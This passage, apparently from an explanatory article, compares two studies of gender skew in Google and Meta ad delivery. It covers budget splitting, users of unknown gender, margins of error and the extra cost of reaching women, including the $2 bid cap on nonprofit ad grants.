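| One gender plus unknown users | 0.547 (0.533–0.561) | 0.494 (0.478–0.511) |

In the campaign for clicks, targeting one gender at a time removed about half of the skew. Adding unknown users barely changed the male share, and the difference is well within the margin of error. In the campaign for conversions, single-gender targeting overshot and created a skew towards men. The version with unknown users came closer to an even split, but that change could also be due to chance.

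The results are too weak to support Corpus and Koenecke's conclusion that including unknown users reduces skew. They count an audience as balanced if the margin of error includes 50%, but a shorter test has a wider margin, so its audience is more likely to count as balanced. They also compare data from spring to autumn of one year with data from the first weeks of the next, when different people may be thinking about starting a business.

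When the agency targeted one gender at a time, it split its spending almost evenly, with 49.9% going to men's campaigns, but men still got more impressions. The shares of spending and impressions imply that an impression cost about 10% more for a woman than for a man, so the agency would have needed to give the women's campaigns a larger budget to get equal impressions.

The true gender balance also depends on how many of the users of unknown gender are men. Suppose an ad has 385 impressions to men, 315 to women and 300 to users of unknown gender. Men account for 55% of the impressions where gender is known, but if 115 of the 300 unknown impressions went to men, the total would be evenly split. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possibilities. The version with unknown users was usually closer to balance than the original campaign, but both were skewed towards men if most of the unknown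 users were men.

Leaving out unknown users would make the figures easier to control, but some of the people a public service most wants to help could then never see its ads. For a state agency, a slightly uneven audience seems better than one that excludes those people.

### Does splitting save money?

The two studies compared the cost of budget splitting with different baselines. Imana and colleagues found that it was cheaper than VRS, while Corpus and Koenecke found that it was substantially more expensive than an ordinary campaign aimed at everyone.

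Both findings can be true. Suppose an ordinary ad costs $10 for every 1,000 people it reaches. VRS would raise that by about 12%, to $11.20. If splitting the budget raised it to $10.60 instead, splitting would be cheaper than VRS but still more expensive than the ordinary ad.

The studies also measured different costs. Imana and colleagues measured the cost of reaching each unique person on Meta's platforms, whereas Corpus and Koenecke measured the cost per impression on Google Search, where the same person can count several times. The Google campaigns cost most per impression when they targeted only men or only women. Adding users of unknown gender lowered the cost, probably because a wider audience gives Google more chances to show the ad cheaply, but it still cost more than targeting everyone.

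No one has yet compared an ordinary campaign, VRS and budget splitting on the same platform at the same time. Until someone does, an advertiser should expect to pay extra for a balanced audience.

Some advertisers aren't allowed to pay the higher price of reaching an expensive group. Google gives free advertising to non-profit organisations, but those grants limit bids to $2 a click. If clicks from women cost $2.50 and clicks from men cost $1.80, a charity can set aside half of its grant for women and still fail to reach them. Corpus and Koenecke recommend removing the limit, which would let charities decide whether reaching an expensive group is worth the money.
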